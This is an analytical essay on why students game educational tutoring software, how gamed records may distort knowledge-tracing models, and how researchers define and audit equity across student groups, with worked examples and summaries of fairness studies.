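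Students with performance goals worked more slowly than other students and made fewer mistakes. They may have been trying to get each step right, though the researchers had expected them to rush through as many problems as possible. The questionnaire used only two questions to identify performance goals, so it might have missed students who cared about finishing first. Still, the result counts against the idea that students game mainly to look successful.

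The teachers may have been reluctant to blame the software because one of its creators gave them the survey. What they said about frustration has more support, since other research links gaming more closely to frustration than to general disengagement. But a student can be frustrated by the mathematics, the software, or being stuck on material they gamed their way past a month earlier.

Baker, Roll and colleagues suggest several ways that dislike of the software could lead to gaming. A student who doubts that a computer can give useful help may see gaming as her only option when she gets stuck. A student who thinks the computer doesn't care how much he learns may decide not to care either. Gaming may also be a way to refuse to work with disliked software without the teacher noticing. A student who has given up on the hints is in a similar position to one whom the lesson has failed. A student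 who quietly refuses to work is making a choice, but isn't trying to gain an advantage over anyone.

### Effort while gaming

The ten university students in the think-aloud study by Zhang and colleagues said more while gaming than while not gaming. They would be expected to say less if gaming were simply an absence of effort. The researchers divided the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each, and coders labelled 39 of them as gaming.

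Part of the gap arose because the more talkative students gamed more often. The gap fell from 42 percent to 18 percent when the researchers adjusted for how much each student usually said. Students read out or restated information from the screen in 46 percent of the gaming clips and in 24 percent of the other clips. One student read a hint about molecular weight, wondered aloud where the number belonged, and typed it in to see what would happen.

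How much students say is an imperfect measure of how much they think. Clicking through hints puts more text on the screen, and reading that text aloud adds words without requiring much thought. A researcher also prompted anyone who stayed silent for more than five seconds.

The evidence that students planned less while gaming is weaker than it looks. Planning appeared in about 8 of the 39 gaming clips and 21 of the 78 others. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming lowered the odds of planning to 0.55 of their usual level, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.55, which is far too narrow for so few clips. A simple calculation from the counts gives an odds ratio of 0.7 and an interval of about 0.3 to 1.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that students used more information from the screen while gaming is stronger, with an interval of about 1.2 to 6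 by the same method.

That difference alone shows that gaming can involve work. A student may read a hint, figure out what it implies for the empty box, type an answer, see that it is wrong and try again. This is a reason not to call students lazy for gaming. It does not show that they had no choice, because working to extract an answer is deliberate. They might have put the same effort into solving the problem if the hints had explained it better.

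These volunteers took part for a $15 gift card, so they were probably not gaming to compete for grades. On average they rated their own skill at this kind of problem slightly above the middle of a five-point scale, so their reasons may differ from those of a struggling child in a compulsory lesson. Zhang and colleagues accept that gaming may be a sensible response to a deadline or a badly designed system, even though it is a bad way to learn.

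### Differences between groups

Low prior attainment is the best-supported difference between students who game and those who don't. But many of the low-scoring students in the 2004 classrooms were never observed gaming, so low attainment does not make gaming inevitable.

Boys seem to game more than girls. Baker and colleagues found much less gaming among girls, and this difference statistically accounted for the link between gender and learning (*Gaming the System Mediates the Relationship Between Gender and Learning Outcomes in a Digital Learning Game*, cited in Gurung, Feng and colleagues, *Coasting Through Class*, 2026). As with Decimal Point's advantage over the plain version, something else, such as greater care or interest, could explain both the gaming and the learning. Boys also guess rapidly more often than girls on the PISA tests.

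Differences by school location are small and unstable. Baker and Gowda (2010), in *An Analysis of the Differences in the Frequency of Students’ Disengagement*, applied detectors to a full year of geometry logs from three Pennsylvania high schools. They also compared the schools over the third to eighth hours of use, because teachers used the software for very different amounts of time.

| | Urban school | Suburban school | Rural school |
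|---|---|---|---|
| students | 34 | 88 | 434 |
| average hours of use | 51 | 35 | 9 |
| children below the poverty line in the community | 30.8% | 2.5% | 18.4% |
| time spent gaming, full year | 7.4% | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| time spent gaming, hours 3 to 8 | 4.7% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| time off task, full year | 34.1% | 15.4% | 20.4% |

The urban school had the most gaming over the year and the least in the early hours. In both comparisons, the school explained less than 2 percent of the variation in gaming between students. Time off task and carelessness differed much more between schools. When students seemed to know a skill, the estimated chance of a wrong answer was 0.50 in the urban school and 0.27 in the rural one, though shallow knowledge could produce the same pattern as carelessness.

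A comparison of three schools cannot separate the effects of income from those of race, location or teaching. Every student in the urban school was African American, and 99 percent qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. In the suburban school, 98 percent were white and 4 percent qualified. Gaming also rose later in the year, most of all in the urban school, perhaps because the novelty of the software had worn off or because students had reached lessons that prompted more gaming.

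Gurung and colleagues had data on individual students, but they measured "coasting" rather than gaming. Coasting is the class time that students lose by starting late, sitting idle or stopping early. Among 1,425 ASSISTments students in 17 American states, it did not differ detectably by family income, race, English-learner status or whether the school was urban or rural. Boys coasted slightly more than girls, but the gap vanished when the researchers excluded the time after a student had finished an assignment.

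A study of coasting gives no good reason to expect poorer students or English learners to game more, but its data are too limited to detect a moderate difference. Lunch eligibility, the study's proxy for income, was missing for 29 percent of students. English-learner status was missing for 25 percent, and only about 120 students were recorded as English learners.

How students game appears to depend more on the software than on the student population. *Variations of Gaming Behaviors Across Populations of Students and Across Learning Environments* (Paquette and Baker, 2017) compared 13 patterns of action that indicate gaming, such as entering similar answers in quick succession. The patterns varied more between three tutoring systems than between groups of students using the same system. A difference between groups in one system may therefore not appear in another.

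### Three students who click through the hints

These averages cannot show whether a particular student is to blame. Students who game tend to do it on steps they find hard, but, as Baker and colleagues note, most students don't game. Blame depends on whether the student had a reasonable alternative and could foresee the harm. The three students below might all leave the same log of several quick hint requests followed by the answer, so neither the software nor a teacher reading its report could easily tell them apart.

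Suppose a capable student in a hurry has ten problems left. He could solve most of them in ten minutes, but he clicks through them in one. Because he could have done the work honestly, he is responsible for the shortcut. If the class is graded on a curve, he can also see that his credit may take a place from another student.

He is less responsible for contaminating the data. Few students have reason to suspect that their answers will help set the parameters for next year's class, but the company that refits the model knows this. He may also have a fair complaint about the assignment, because if he had already shown that he knew the skill, he had little to learn from the ten problems.

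Suppose a student cannot read the problem, perhaps because he is still learning English. The hints don't help, because they are written too. He can ask the teacher, sit and wait, or click until the software shows him something to type. If asking means admitting in front of the class that he can't read the problem, clicking is an understandable choice. He would be more to blame if he had refused the teacher's offer to read the problems to him.

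A student who can't read the problems may still know the mathematics, but BKT has no parameter for reading and will treat his wrong answers as evidence that he lacks the skill. His teacher may misjudge him too. One teacher in the ASSISTments survey explained gaming with the words "do not want to read", and from across a classroom, a student who can't read may look much the same as a student who doesn't want to. The reading level of hints did not enter the model that explained 56 percent of the differences in gaming between algebra lessons. But that model compared lessons, so it is weak evidence about a student who finds every lesson too hard to read.

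The third student has a badly written lesson. She can do the arithmetic but cannot tell which box to fill in first, and the early hints give general principles. Only the last hint shows her what to do. If she opens it to find out what the lesson requires, she is not gaming by the definition used here, even if a detector labels her that way. If she then clicks through every remaining step without trying, she is gaming, but she shares the responsibility with the developer, who can see from the logs that students game this lesson more than other lessons and can fix it once for everyone.

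Some of her classmates will have worked through the same lesson honestly, so it was possible. But they may have known more at the start or had someone to ask, so their success doesn't show that the lesson made a reasonable demand on her. Her excuse covers only the lesson that caused the trouble. If the next one is clear and she still clicks straight to the answers, she is in much the same position as the student in a hurry.

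## What equity requires of a tutoring system

Whether the effects of gaming on the rest of the class are inequitable depends on what equity means, regardless of who is to blame for the gaming. Researchers usually state the aim of equity broadly. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) describes online learning as a potential way to bring "high-quality and equitable education" by adapting to each student. In *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, Holstein and Doroudi (2021) describe the more specific hope that software could give many more students the benefits of one-on-one tutoring and so narrow achievement gaps between groups.

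Tutoring systems usually pursue equity through mastery learning, which, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Mastery learning*, keeps the outcome constant and varies the time each student takes to reach it. In principle, every student ends up with the same skills.

The word "equity" covers several aims that can conflict. *Conceptions of Educational Equity* (Levinson, Geron and Brighouse, 2022) lists five current meanings: equal distributions of outcomes across populations, equal outcomes for every child, equal resources, equal experiences and equal growth. A tutor that gives one student 12 exercises and her classmate 6, so that both learn to add fractions, pursues equal outcomes through unequal experiences.

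### Equal treatment and narrower gaps

People often use "equality" for treating everyone the same and "equity" for treating students according to their needs. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, argues that different treatment is only a means to equity, which should be judged by whether unjust gaps in outcomes shrink. Adaptive software routinely treats students differently, but it may not meet that standard. Methods that choose the best next step for each student usually try to raise the expected result, which may narrow a gap, widen it or leave it unchanged. Suk adds that choosing to aim for narrower gaps is itself a value judgement.

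In *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, Kizilcec and Lee (2020) define equality and equity by outcomes. A technology achieves equality if every group gains the same amount, and equity if the group that started behind gains more. Suppose two groups of equal size average 60 and 80 on a test. If a tutor adds 10 points to both averages, the gap stays at 20. If it adds 15 points to the lower average and 5 to the higher, the overall average also rises by 10, but the gap falls to 10. Most of the research on educational technology that Kizilcec and Lee cite found that the group already ahead gained more.

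Results for tutoring systems look closer to equal gains. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of American studies, reports an average benefit of 0.27 standard deviations both in studies that targeted low achievers and in those that targeted English learners, and 0.30 in those that targeted students in poverty. The average was 0.23 in studies of students with low prior knowledge and 0.28 in studies without that focus. Several of these estimates are too uncertain to rule out no benefit. If they are roughly right, giving everyone such a system would leave gaps about the same. The gaps would narrow only if the students who are behind got the system and the others did not.

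Holstein and Doroudi discuss the objection that it is wrong to hold back advanced students for the sake of equity. They suggest that software could keep a class roughly together and give fast students harder work on the same topic, instead of letting them move many chapters ahead.

### Four standards

Broad aims are too vague to show whether a particular effect of gaming is inequitable. The four standards below are more precise, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same classroom.

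**Equal predictive accuracy** requires the model to predict answers as well for one group of students as for another. If researchers measure accuracy by AUC, the AUC must be the same in every group. Kizilcec and Lee also describe criteria for decisions, such as declaring a skill mastered. One of these, sufficiency, would require that among the students who pass, the same share in each group really know the skill.

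Equal AUCs do not ensure that students learn well or that groups learn equally. Tschiatschek and colleagues simulated two groups with 20 skills to learn, one with a learning probability of 0.1 and the other with 0.3. When each group had a model with its own true parameters, the AUCs were 0.74 and 0.67, but both groups learned 96 percent of the skills. When both groups shared one model, with parameters that made the AUCs almost identical (0.672 and 0.673), the slower group learned 29 percent of the skills and the faster group 75 percent. The shared model's learning probability was set at 0.65, so it stopped practice much too soon for both groups.

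**Equal final knowledge** is the standard that Doroudi and Brunskill use. An outcome is equitable if students from different groups reach the same level of knowledge after instruction. For a single skill, the equity gap is

share of fast learners who learn the skill − share of slow learners who learn it

and equity requires a gap of zero. The time students take does not count. A school could therefore meet the standard by giving everyone an enormous amount of practice, so Doroudi and Brunskill also want to keep unnecessary practice low. They treat an equal amount of unnecessary practice for each group as a secondary concern.

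**Full knowledge in the least time** comes from Tschiatschek and colleagues, who base it on two principles of medical ethics, doing the best for people and doing them no harm. Let K be the number of skills to teach. For a given student and a given way of choosing exercises, let L be the number of skills the student can expect to know at the end and T the expected number of exercises. The tutoring is equitable for that student only if

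L = K, and no other way of reaching L = K has a smaller T

The system is equitable only if this holds for every student. Real systems generally cannot achieve this, because the software would have to know before the first exercise how each student learns. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore also give a rule for comparing two systems that teach the same number of skills. One is more equitable than the other if no student needs more exercises under it. The rule often gives no answer. For example, it does not rank their adaptive model above the pooled one, because the two taught different numbers of skills and slow learners did more exercises under the adaptive model.

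**Reward in proportion to effort** requires that

reward ÷ effort

be the same for every student. A standard of this kind seems to lie behind the complaint by Liu and colleagues that gaming students may score higher by avoiding effort. It also has some support in philosophy. Calvert, in *Luck, Choice and Educational Equality*, discusses two views set out by the philosopher Harry Brighouse. The meritocratic view rules out class background as a legitimate influence on achievement, and the radical view rules out natural talent as well. If talent should not count, a fast learner deserves no extra credit for being fast, and effort is an obvious thing to reward instead.

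Effort is hard to measure fairly. Time spent working is easy to log, but giving credit for time spent at home would favour students with more free time. Gurung and colleagues cite research showing that Black and Hispanic students in the United States have less free time than White or Asian students. They define "extra effort" as starting another assignment in class after finishing the first. Students who did this scored higher on standardised tests, but the measure misses slower students who work hard for the whole class without finishing the first assignment.

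Mental work does not distinguish honest students from those who game the system either, since Zhang and colleagues found that students were more likely to notice their errors while gaming. To exclude gaming, the standard would have to count only effort aimed at learning, but logs do not record a student's aims.

### Two extra exercises for everyone else

In a hypothetical class of 20 students practising one skill, eight fast learners acquire it at their sixth exercise and eight slow learners at their twelfth. The other four game the system by copying answers from its hints. The system counts these answers as correct, so the four pass after three exercises without learning anything. An exercise takes a minute to do honestly and 20 seconds to copy, and everyone who passes gets 10 points.

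Suppose that, without contamination, the software stops giving each ordinary student exercises as soon as she has learned the skill. Gaming then changes the shared parameters, and every ordinary student has to do two more exercises.

The model now underestimates what ordinary students know. If it does so equally for fast and slow learners, it still meets the standard of equal predictive accuracy, because that standard permits a model that is equally inaccurate for both groups.

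The class also meets the standard of equal final knowledge, since all 16 ordinary students learn the skill. Each also does two unnecessary exercises, which is a third more work for a fast learner and a sixth more for a slow one. But this result depends on leaving out the four students who copied. If they were all slow learners and the school included them, only 8 of 12 slow learners would know the skill, and the class would fail the standard with or without the extra exercises.

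The system does not meet the standard of full knowledge in the least time for any of the 16 ordinary students, who together do 32 exercises that teach them nothing.

For reward and effort, the table counts time as effort:

| Students | Points per minute before contamination | Points per minute with two extra exercises |
|---|---|---|
| fast learners | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| slow learners | 0.83 | 0.71 |
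| students who copy | 10 | 10 |

The class failed this standard even before gaming affected other students' practice. Mastery learning gives students the same label for different amounts of work, so a slow learner always gets less credit per minute of work than a fast one. The extra exercises increase the copying students' advantage over slow learners from 12 times to 14 times, but they also slightly narrow the gap between fast and slow learners.

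### When slow learners move on too early

If contamination instead makes the model overestimate slow learners' mastery, it stops them after 10 exercises, two before they would have acquired the skill, while fast learners still stop at 6.

| Standard | Two extra exercises for ordinary students | Slow learners stop two exercises early |
|---|---|---|
| equal predictive accuracy | met if errors are equal | may be met on AUC, but not on sufficiency |
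| equal final knowledge | met | not met |
| full knowledge in the least time | not met for any ordinary student | met for fast learners, not for slow ones |
| reward in proportion to effort | not met | not met, but fast and slow learners are closer |

The equity gap is now 100 percentage points, because all eight fast learners have the skill and none of the slow ones do. An audit that compared only AUCs might miss this gap, as it would have in the simulation by Tschiatschek and colleagues.

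Under the effort standard, slow learners' reward perversely looks fairer even though they have learned nothing, because they get their 10 points in 10 minutes, or 1 point a minute instead of 0.83. If knowledge counted as the reward instead of points, their reward would look less fair. A school that adopts the standard therefore has to decide what counts as the reward as well as how to measure effort.

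Leaving without the skill and doing extra practice both fall short of the standard of full knowledge in the least time. The standard doesn't determine which is worse, because it can be used to compare systems only when they teach the same number of skills. Doroudi and Brunskill hold that leaving without the skill is worse. Later lessons build on earlier ones, so the share of students left behind could start small and grow with each step.

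That ranking is persuasive for a single skill but less so for a course with limited time. In *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*, Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026) say that overpractice, the continued practice of skills a student has already mastered, can slow progress through the material. Suppose a class has 14 hours for a long list of similar skills. If each skill takes a slow learner 12 minutes and a fast learner 6, they master 70 and 140 skills. With two extra minutes of practice per skill, they master only 60 and 105.

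It has also narrowed the gap between them, from 70 skills to 45. A school that looked only at the gap would count this as progress, even though every ordinary student is worse off. A sensible equity standard has to consider both how much the disadvantaged group learns and how far behind it is.

### The argument that gaming makes education less equitable

Liu and colleagues argue that gaming conflicts with the purpose of adaptive learning. Their reasoning fits in a few sentences of the paper's discussion, and it depends on five premises:

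1. Gamed records enter the training data that all students share.
2. These records make the system's estimates worse for ordinary students.
3. Students who game get higher scores.
4. Educational resources follow scores.
5. The students who lose are the ones equity is meant to help.

The paper argues for these fairness steps, but its experiment measured only AUC, which bears indirectly on the second premise. Liu and colleagues did not measure students' scores, the distribution of resources or the effects on disadvantaged groups, and they use "may" in most of their fairness claims.

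In this argument, gaming could harm other students either through the model (the first and second premises) or through undeserved credit (the third and fourth). Either harm could be enough to create inequity, but both depend on the fifth premise, because a harm that fell mainly on advantaged students would not widen the gaps that matter for equity.

#### Do gamed records reach the shared model?

Data from students who game a tutoring system cannot affect its model unless someone refits the model. Noh and colleagues list the default Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT) values in TutorShop, a platform that hosts tutoring systems: 0.25 for the prior, 0.22 for learning, 0.2 for guess and 0.1 for slip. With these values, a student needs three correct answers in a row for the estimated probability of knowing a skill to reach 0.95. As long as a tutor keeps the defaults, gaming by earlier students does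 not change this requirement.

Data preparation can also remove some misleading records. In their equation-solving data, Noh and colleagues kept only first responses and marked steps as wrong when students used hints, so answers copied from hints could not inflate estimates of students' knowledge. These are good reasons to doubt the premise for some systems, but not for systems like MATHia, whose developers often refit models on pooled logs.

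#### Do estimates get worse for ordinary students?

Ordinary students do not necessarily learn less from a less accurate model. In the two-group simulation by Tschiatschek and colleagues, the group with the lower AUC under its own true model learned as much as the other group. Contamination can even help slow learners if it lowers a pooled learning rate that was too high for them. The premise that students learn less from a less accurate model may therefore hold for fast learners but not for the slow learners who matter most for equity.

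#### Do students who game score higher?

The students who damage the model most are probably not the ones who gain undeserved credit. In the simulation, random errors reduced AUC far more than hint abuse, which barely affected average AUC. But random guessers mostly get wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues say that the system may underestimate these students and give them work that is too easy. Hint abuse, by contrast, can raise a student's score if the system gives credit for copied answers.

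Copying from a chatbot could combine the two, but the simulation did not include it.

#### Do resources follow scores?

Many educational resources go to students with low scores. A mastery system gives more practice to students whose estimated mastery of a skill is low, and *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) notes that tutoring often targets lower-performing students. Some systems bring in a tutor when a student makes particular errors. In those systems, a student who guesses wrongly might take up a tutor's time, while one who copies correct answers would get no help.

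The same paper, however, cites research on voluntary tutoring in which students who were more engaged or faced fewer barriers were sometimes more likely to use it and benefit from it. That could widen gaps, but because of engagement rather than high scores. The premise is most plausible where students compete for a limited number of places or top grades.

#### Who loses?

Students who game may be disadvantaged. They tend to be low attainers, who are among the students adaptive learning is meant to help. Gurung and colleagues found that coasting differed between students with and without a special-education plan, and cite research showing that students with such plans can struggle to use learning software without enough support. Coasting differs from gaming, but these findings are a reason to check whether some apparent gaming comes from unmet needs.

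If low-attaining students gain most of the undeserved credit, gaming would narrow the gap in scores but leave the gap in knowledge unchanged or wider. Suppose half of a low-attaining group know a skill and another third pass by copying. The school's report would show 83 percent mastery, and the students who most needed help would be hard to find.

Many low-attaining students don't game, but they depend on the same model as those who do. Gaming may therefore harm some disadvantaged students because they do it themselves, and others because it distorts the model's shared estimates. Liu and colleagues suggest that systems give priority to students who behave normally. This might protect an honest student who is struggling, but it could also take support away from a classmate who started gaming because he was struggling too.

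## Whether prediction errors fall unevenly across groups and grow over time

When gaming makes a model less accurate, it widens educational gaps only if the errors harm students who are already behind more than others. Several audits have compared the accuracy of knowledge tracing across groups of students. Equal accuracy is only one standard of equity, but it is the easiest to check from logs. Small errors could also grow, because the software uses its estimates to choose exercises and then updates those estimates from the student's answers.

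### The area between two curves

A program can label an answer in advance as right if its predicted probability of being right is above a cutoff, and as wrong otherwise. A low cutoff correctly labels most of the right answers but mislabels many wrong ones as right. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of right answers labelled correctly against the share of wrong answers mislabelled, for every possible cutoff. The area under this curve is the AUC.

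Each group of students has its own curve, and two groups can have the same AUC even if their curves differ. Suppose group A's curve is on average 0.06 higher than group B's over the left half of the plot and 0.06 lower over the right half. The model works better for group A at strict cutoffs and better for group B at lenient ones, but the differences cancel in the AUC. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, introduced a measure called ABROCA that adds the differences instead:

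ABROCA = ∫ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

Here t is the share of wrong answers mislabelled as right. In the example, the AUCs differ by 0 and ABROCA is 0.06.

Because ABROCA ignores the sign of the difference between two curves, the small chance differences that always appear in small samples add up instead of cancelling. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups for whom a model was equally accurate, with an AUC of 0.8. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test answers, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The inflation was worse when one group was much smaller than the other or when most answers were right.

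An audit therefore has to compare its result with what chance would produce. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) proposes shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating ABROCA after each shuffle. If few shuffles give a value as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

This test prevents false alarms, but it often misses real differences. With 1,000 test answers split evenly between two groups, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' AUCs were at least 0.1 apart. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 answers were far too few. A small study that finds no bias may have had too little data to detect it.

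### Two audits of Bayesian knowledge tracing

In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024) fitted BKT to a year of MATHia data from 5,856 students in one American school district and found almost no difference in AUC between groups. The overall AUC was 0.782. It was 0.783 for economically disadvantaged students and 0.779 for the others, and 0.790 for English learners and 0.780 for the rest.

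The largest gap between two separate groups was 0.017, and one of those groups had only 14 students. When the researchers combined characteristics, such as ethnicity and English-learner status, the largest gap was 0.033. Small samples are a problem for the rarer groups but not for the main comparisons, because students solved an average of 1,425 steps each.

Zambrano and colleagues suggest that the large dataset and the students' shared school district helped. MATHia's developers have also spent years revising exercises that BKT predicted badly. Another possible reason is that 72 percent of the students were economically disadvantaged, so the shared parameters mostly described them. In a district where such students are a small minority, the parameters would mostly describe their classmates.

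Stinar, Lee and colleagues, in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, studied 8,549 MATHia students over two school years. They used an existing model to estimate reading ability from how students worked through an introductory lesson, and classed the lowest quarter as "emerging readers". BKT's typical error was about the same size for both groups, but its average predictions were off in opposite directions:

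| Year and group | Right first answers | Average prediction | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, emerging readers | 68.7% | 70.8% | +2.1 |
| 2021–22, other students | 77.6% | 75.2% | −2.4 |
| 2022–23, emerging readers | 67.3% | 67.9% | +0.6 |
| 2022–23, other students | 74.8% | 73.3% | −1.5 |

The model predicted slightly too much success for weak readers and too little for everyone else. If the same error carried over to decisions about mastery, weak readers would tend to move on too early and the others would tend to practise too long. In Doroudi and Brunskill's simulation, slow learners likewise moved on too early and fast learners practised too long.

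Stinar and colleagues also looked at 50 skills separately and found bias against emerging readers in 36 of them. By bias they mean that the model predicted mastery less often for emerging readers than for other students. The gap was 26 points for applying exponents and about 1 point for geometric transformations. But emerging readers did get fewer answers right, so even a perfectly accurate model would show gaps, and many of the 36 differences may be correct.

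Gaming could also affect who counts as an emerging reader. The model that estimates reading ability uses the number of attempts and hint requests in the introductory lesson, so it might class a good reader who clicked through the hints as a weak one.

### An audit of four deep models

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited DKT and three newer neural networks, one with an external memory (DKVMN) and two built on attention (SAKT and AKT). Its larger dataset contained 15.9 million answers that 118,971 students gave to multiple-choice mathematics questions on Eedi, a British platform. The paper compared students eligible for free school meals or related funding, a common British measure of poverty, with students who were not.

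All four models were less accurate for the poorer students. AUC was 0.018 lower for these students in three of the models and 0.023 lower in AKT. ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves, ranged from 0.018 to 0.023. None of 200 random shuffles of the group labels produced a value as high as the real one. The test set contained more than a million answers from 1,702 poorer students and 5,085 others, so this audit could detect differences that a typical study would miss.

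AKT had the highest overall AUC (0.807, compared with 0.757 to 0.765 for the others) and the largest gap. Unlike the other three, it estimates the difficulty of each question as well as each skill. When Dang and colleagues removed those estimates, its AUC fell to 0.766 and its ABROCA to 0.018, about the same as the other models. The difficulty estimates therefore helped both groups, but helped the poorer students less.

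The gap also varied between skills. Across 195 skills, AKT's median ABROCA was 0.029, compared with 0.018 expected by chance alone. The highest value for any skill was 0.122. At most 39 skills had a gap unlikely to be due to chance, and the true number may be lower because the test treated each student's answers as independent.

In a second dataset, of Open University coursework, the results depended on what counted as a right answer. When the researchers counted a score of 70 or more as right, the models were less accurate for women. At 60 the difference was not statistically significant, and at 40 it was larger than at 70. Designers of tutoring systems make a similar choice when they decide whether an answer copied from the last hint counts as right, so an audit of the same students could give different results under different scoring rules.

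### Two corrections that did not help

Dang and colleagues tried two standard ways to reduce the gap. Reweighting changes how much each answer counts in training, so that group membership and success are unrelated in the weighted data. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts the student's group from the main model's hidden state, and trains the main model to make those predictions less accurate.

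Neither reweighting nor adversarial training changed ABROCA by more than 0.0015 on the Eedi data. Reweighting also made almost no difference to BKT in the study by Stinar and colleagues. On the Open University data, adversarial training almost eliminated the gap in one model, but only by reducing its AUC from 0.839 to 0.711.

Removing information about groups can do harm even when it works as intended. In the Eedi test data, poorer students answered 53 percent of questions correctly and the others answered 60 percent correctly. A model that predicted the combined average of 58 percent for both groups would overestimate poorer students' scores by more than 5 percentage points and underestimate the others' by between 1 and 2.

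Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, explain how a tutor's decisions are affected when it overestimates a group that is behind. A system that offers help when predicted success is low would offer that group less help. A system that matches exercises to predicted ability would give the group exercises that are too hard, and one with a mastery threshold would stop their practice too early. The error may look small in an overall measure of accuracy, but it is always in the same direction for a given group.

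### What a gap of two points could change

A gap of two AUC points means that, out of every 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model ranks about two fewer correctly. It does not mean that every prediction for a poorer student is two percentage points too low, or show whether these students practise too much or too little.

Some of the gap may come from how widely ability varies within each group rather than from a flaw in the model. Right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart in a group whose members differ widely in ability, so AUC is usually higher there. Tschiatschek and colleagues showed in a simulation that a lower AUC doesn't necessarily mean students learn less.

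Slightly worse ranking is unlikely to change when practice ends for most students, because a mastery decision usually depends on several answers. It could change this for students near the mastery threshold. On a platform with 100,000 students, a change for 1 percent on one skill would affect 1,000 students. The effect would probably be greatest for the skills with the largest gaps, particularly if later lessons depend on them.

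A single cutoff can also produce larger differences between groups than those seen in AUC. When Dang and colleagues counted every prediction above 0.5 as "right", one of the two error rates differed by about 9 percentage points between poorer students and the others. Part of that gap reflects a real difference in how often the two groups succeed. They do not claim that the gap harms students, because showing harm would require studying the decisions a tutor makes.

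### The comparison that would isolate gaming

None of these audits compared models trained with and without gamed records, so none identifies gaming as the cause of unequal accuracy. Dang and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap in their models may come from uneven coverage and wrong labels that are more common in one group. Gaming could produce such labels, but so could reading difficulties or badly written questions.

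To measure gaming's contribution, researchers could train the same model twice, with gamed records present and with them removed. They would then test both versions on the same ordinary students from each group. The effect on the gap between groups A and B would be

(error for A with gaming − error for A without) − (error for B with gaming − error for B without)

Suppose the predictions for ordinary students in a poorer group are 3 points too low when the training data include gaming and 1 point too low when they don't. If the predictions for other students are 2 points and 1 point too low, respectively, gaming has widened the difference in errors between the groups from 0 to 1 point.

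Removing records also leaves less training data, so the researchers would need a third version of the model with the same number of records removed at random from each group. The gaming detector would have to work equally well for both groups. If it misclassified struggling English learners as gaming, the researchers would delete records of honest work from the group the audit was meant to protect. Besides prediction errors, they would need to compare how often each group stopped practising too early or too late.

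Testing researchers have made a similar comparison for average scores. Brookings' *Student test engagement and its impact on achievement gap estimates* describes a sample in which Black high-school students were almost 10 percentage points more likely than white students to guess rapidly enough to affect their scores. NWEA's *Are Achievement Gap Estimates Biased by Differential Student Test Effort?* (2019) reports that rapid guessing increased faster in some groups than in others as students got older, so it could affect how gaps appear to change between grades. But NWEA's *Measuring the impact of test disengagement on estimates of educational effectiveness* (2019) reports that neither removing disengaged students nor adjusting their scores changed estimates of achievement gaps.

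Borghans, Diris and Tavares (2025) found a larger effect with a broader measure of effort. In *Time Well Spent?*, they used response times and the random order of questions to estimate how students would have scored if they had all spent the same amount of time. Differences in effort explained about 25 percent of the socioeconomic gap in mathematics and reading. This result may differ from NWEA's because students can spend less time without guessing rapidly. Like the meta-analysis by Rios and colleagues, all these studies concern how a group's effort affects its own scores, not other people's.

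### When the estimate chooses the next exercise

An error can grow if the software uses its estimate of a student's ability to set the difficulty of exercises. Suppose a student still learning English explains a physics problem correctly, but an automatic grader marks the answer wrong because of her grammar. Her estimate falls, and the software gives her an easier exercise. She solves it, but the estimate rises only a little because the software had already predicted that she would. If she learns less from easy exercises, she falls behind, and her later answers seem to confirm the low estimate.

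Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, analysed this loop mathematically. In their simplified model, the tutor adjusts difficulty until the student's recorded success rate reaches a target, p. The grader marks a share ε of one group's right answers as wrong. The recorded rate is then (1 − ε) times the true rate, so the tutor makes exercises easier until the true rate reaches

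p / (1 − ε)

The model also assumes that students learn only from exercises close to their own level. Let m be the chance of success on the easiest exercise that still teaches them something. Learning stops when the true rate reaches m, which happens at an error rate of

ε* = 1 − p / m

Below this threshold, the affected students get easier exercises but keep learning, while above it they stop learning and gradually forget. With a target of 0.5 and the paper's default settings, m is about 0.52 and the threshold is about 4 percent.

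The threshold is low because the range of useful exercises is narrow. A student learns from an exercise she solves half the time but learns nothing from one she solves 53 percent of the time. Real learning probably doesn't depend so sharply on difficulty.

### The simulation of 10,000 learners

Kamalov and colleagues then simulated 10,000 learners over 100 exercises, with a smoother relation between difficulty and learning. A fifth of the learners were in the affected group, and both groups started with the same range of ability on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grader marked 5 percent of the affected group's right answers as wrong, that group finished at 0.884 and the others at 0.922, so the affected group gained about 9 percent less.

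The tutor in this run used a simple formula that raised or lowered its estimate after each answer. When the researchers replaced it with a neural network of the kind used in DKT, the gap in ability disappeared at that error rate:

| Right answers marked wrong | Gap in ability, simple formula | Gap in ability, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.038 | −0.003 |
| 10% | 0.089 | −0.001 |
| 15% | 0.147 | 0.007 |
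| 20% | 0.206 | 0.025 |
| 30% | 0.306 | 0.086 |

With the network, the tutor still underestimated the affected students and gave them slightly easier exercises, but these were close enough to their level for them to learn normally. The gap also depended on the assumption that students learn almost nothing from exercises outside the ideal range. When those exercises taught a quarter as much as exercises within it, the simple formula produced a gap of only 0.008 at the 5 percent error rate.

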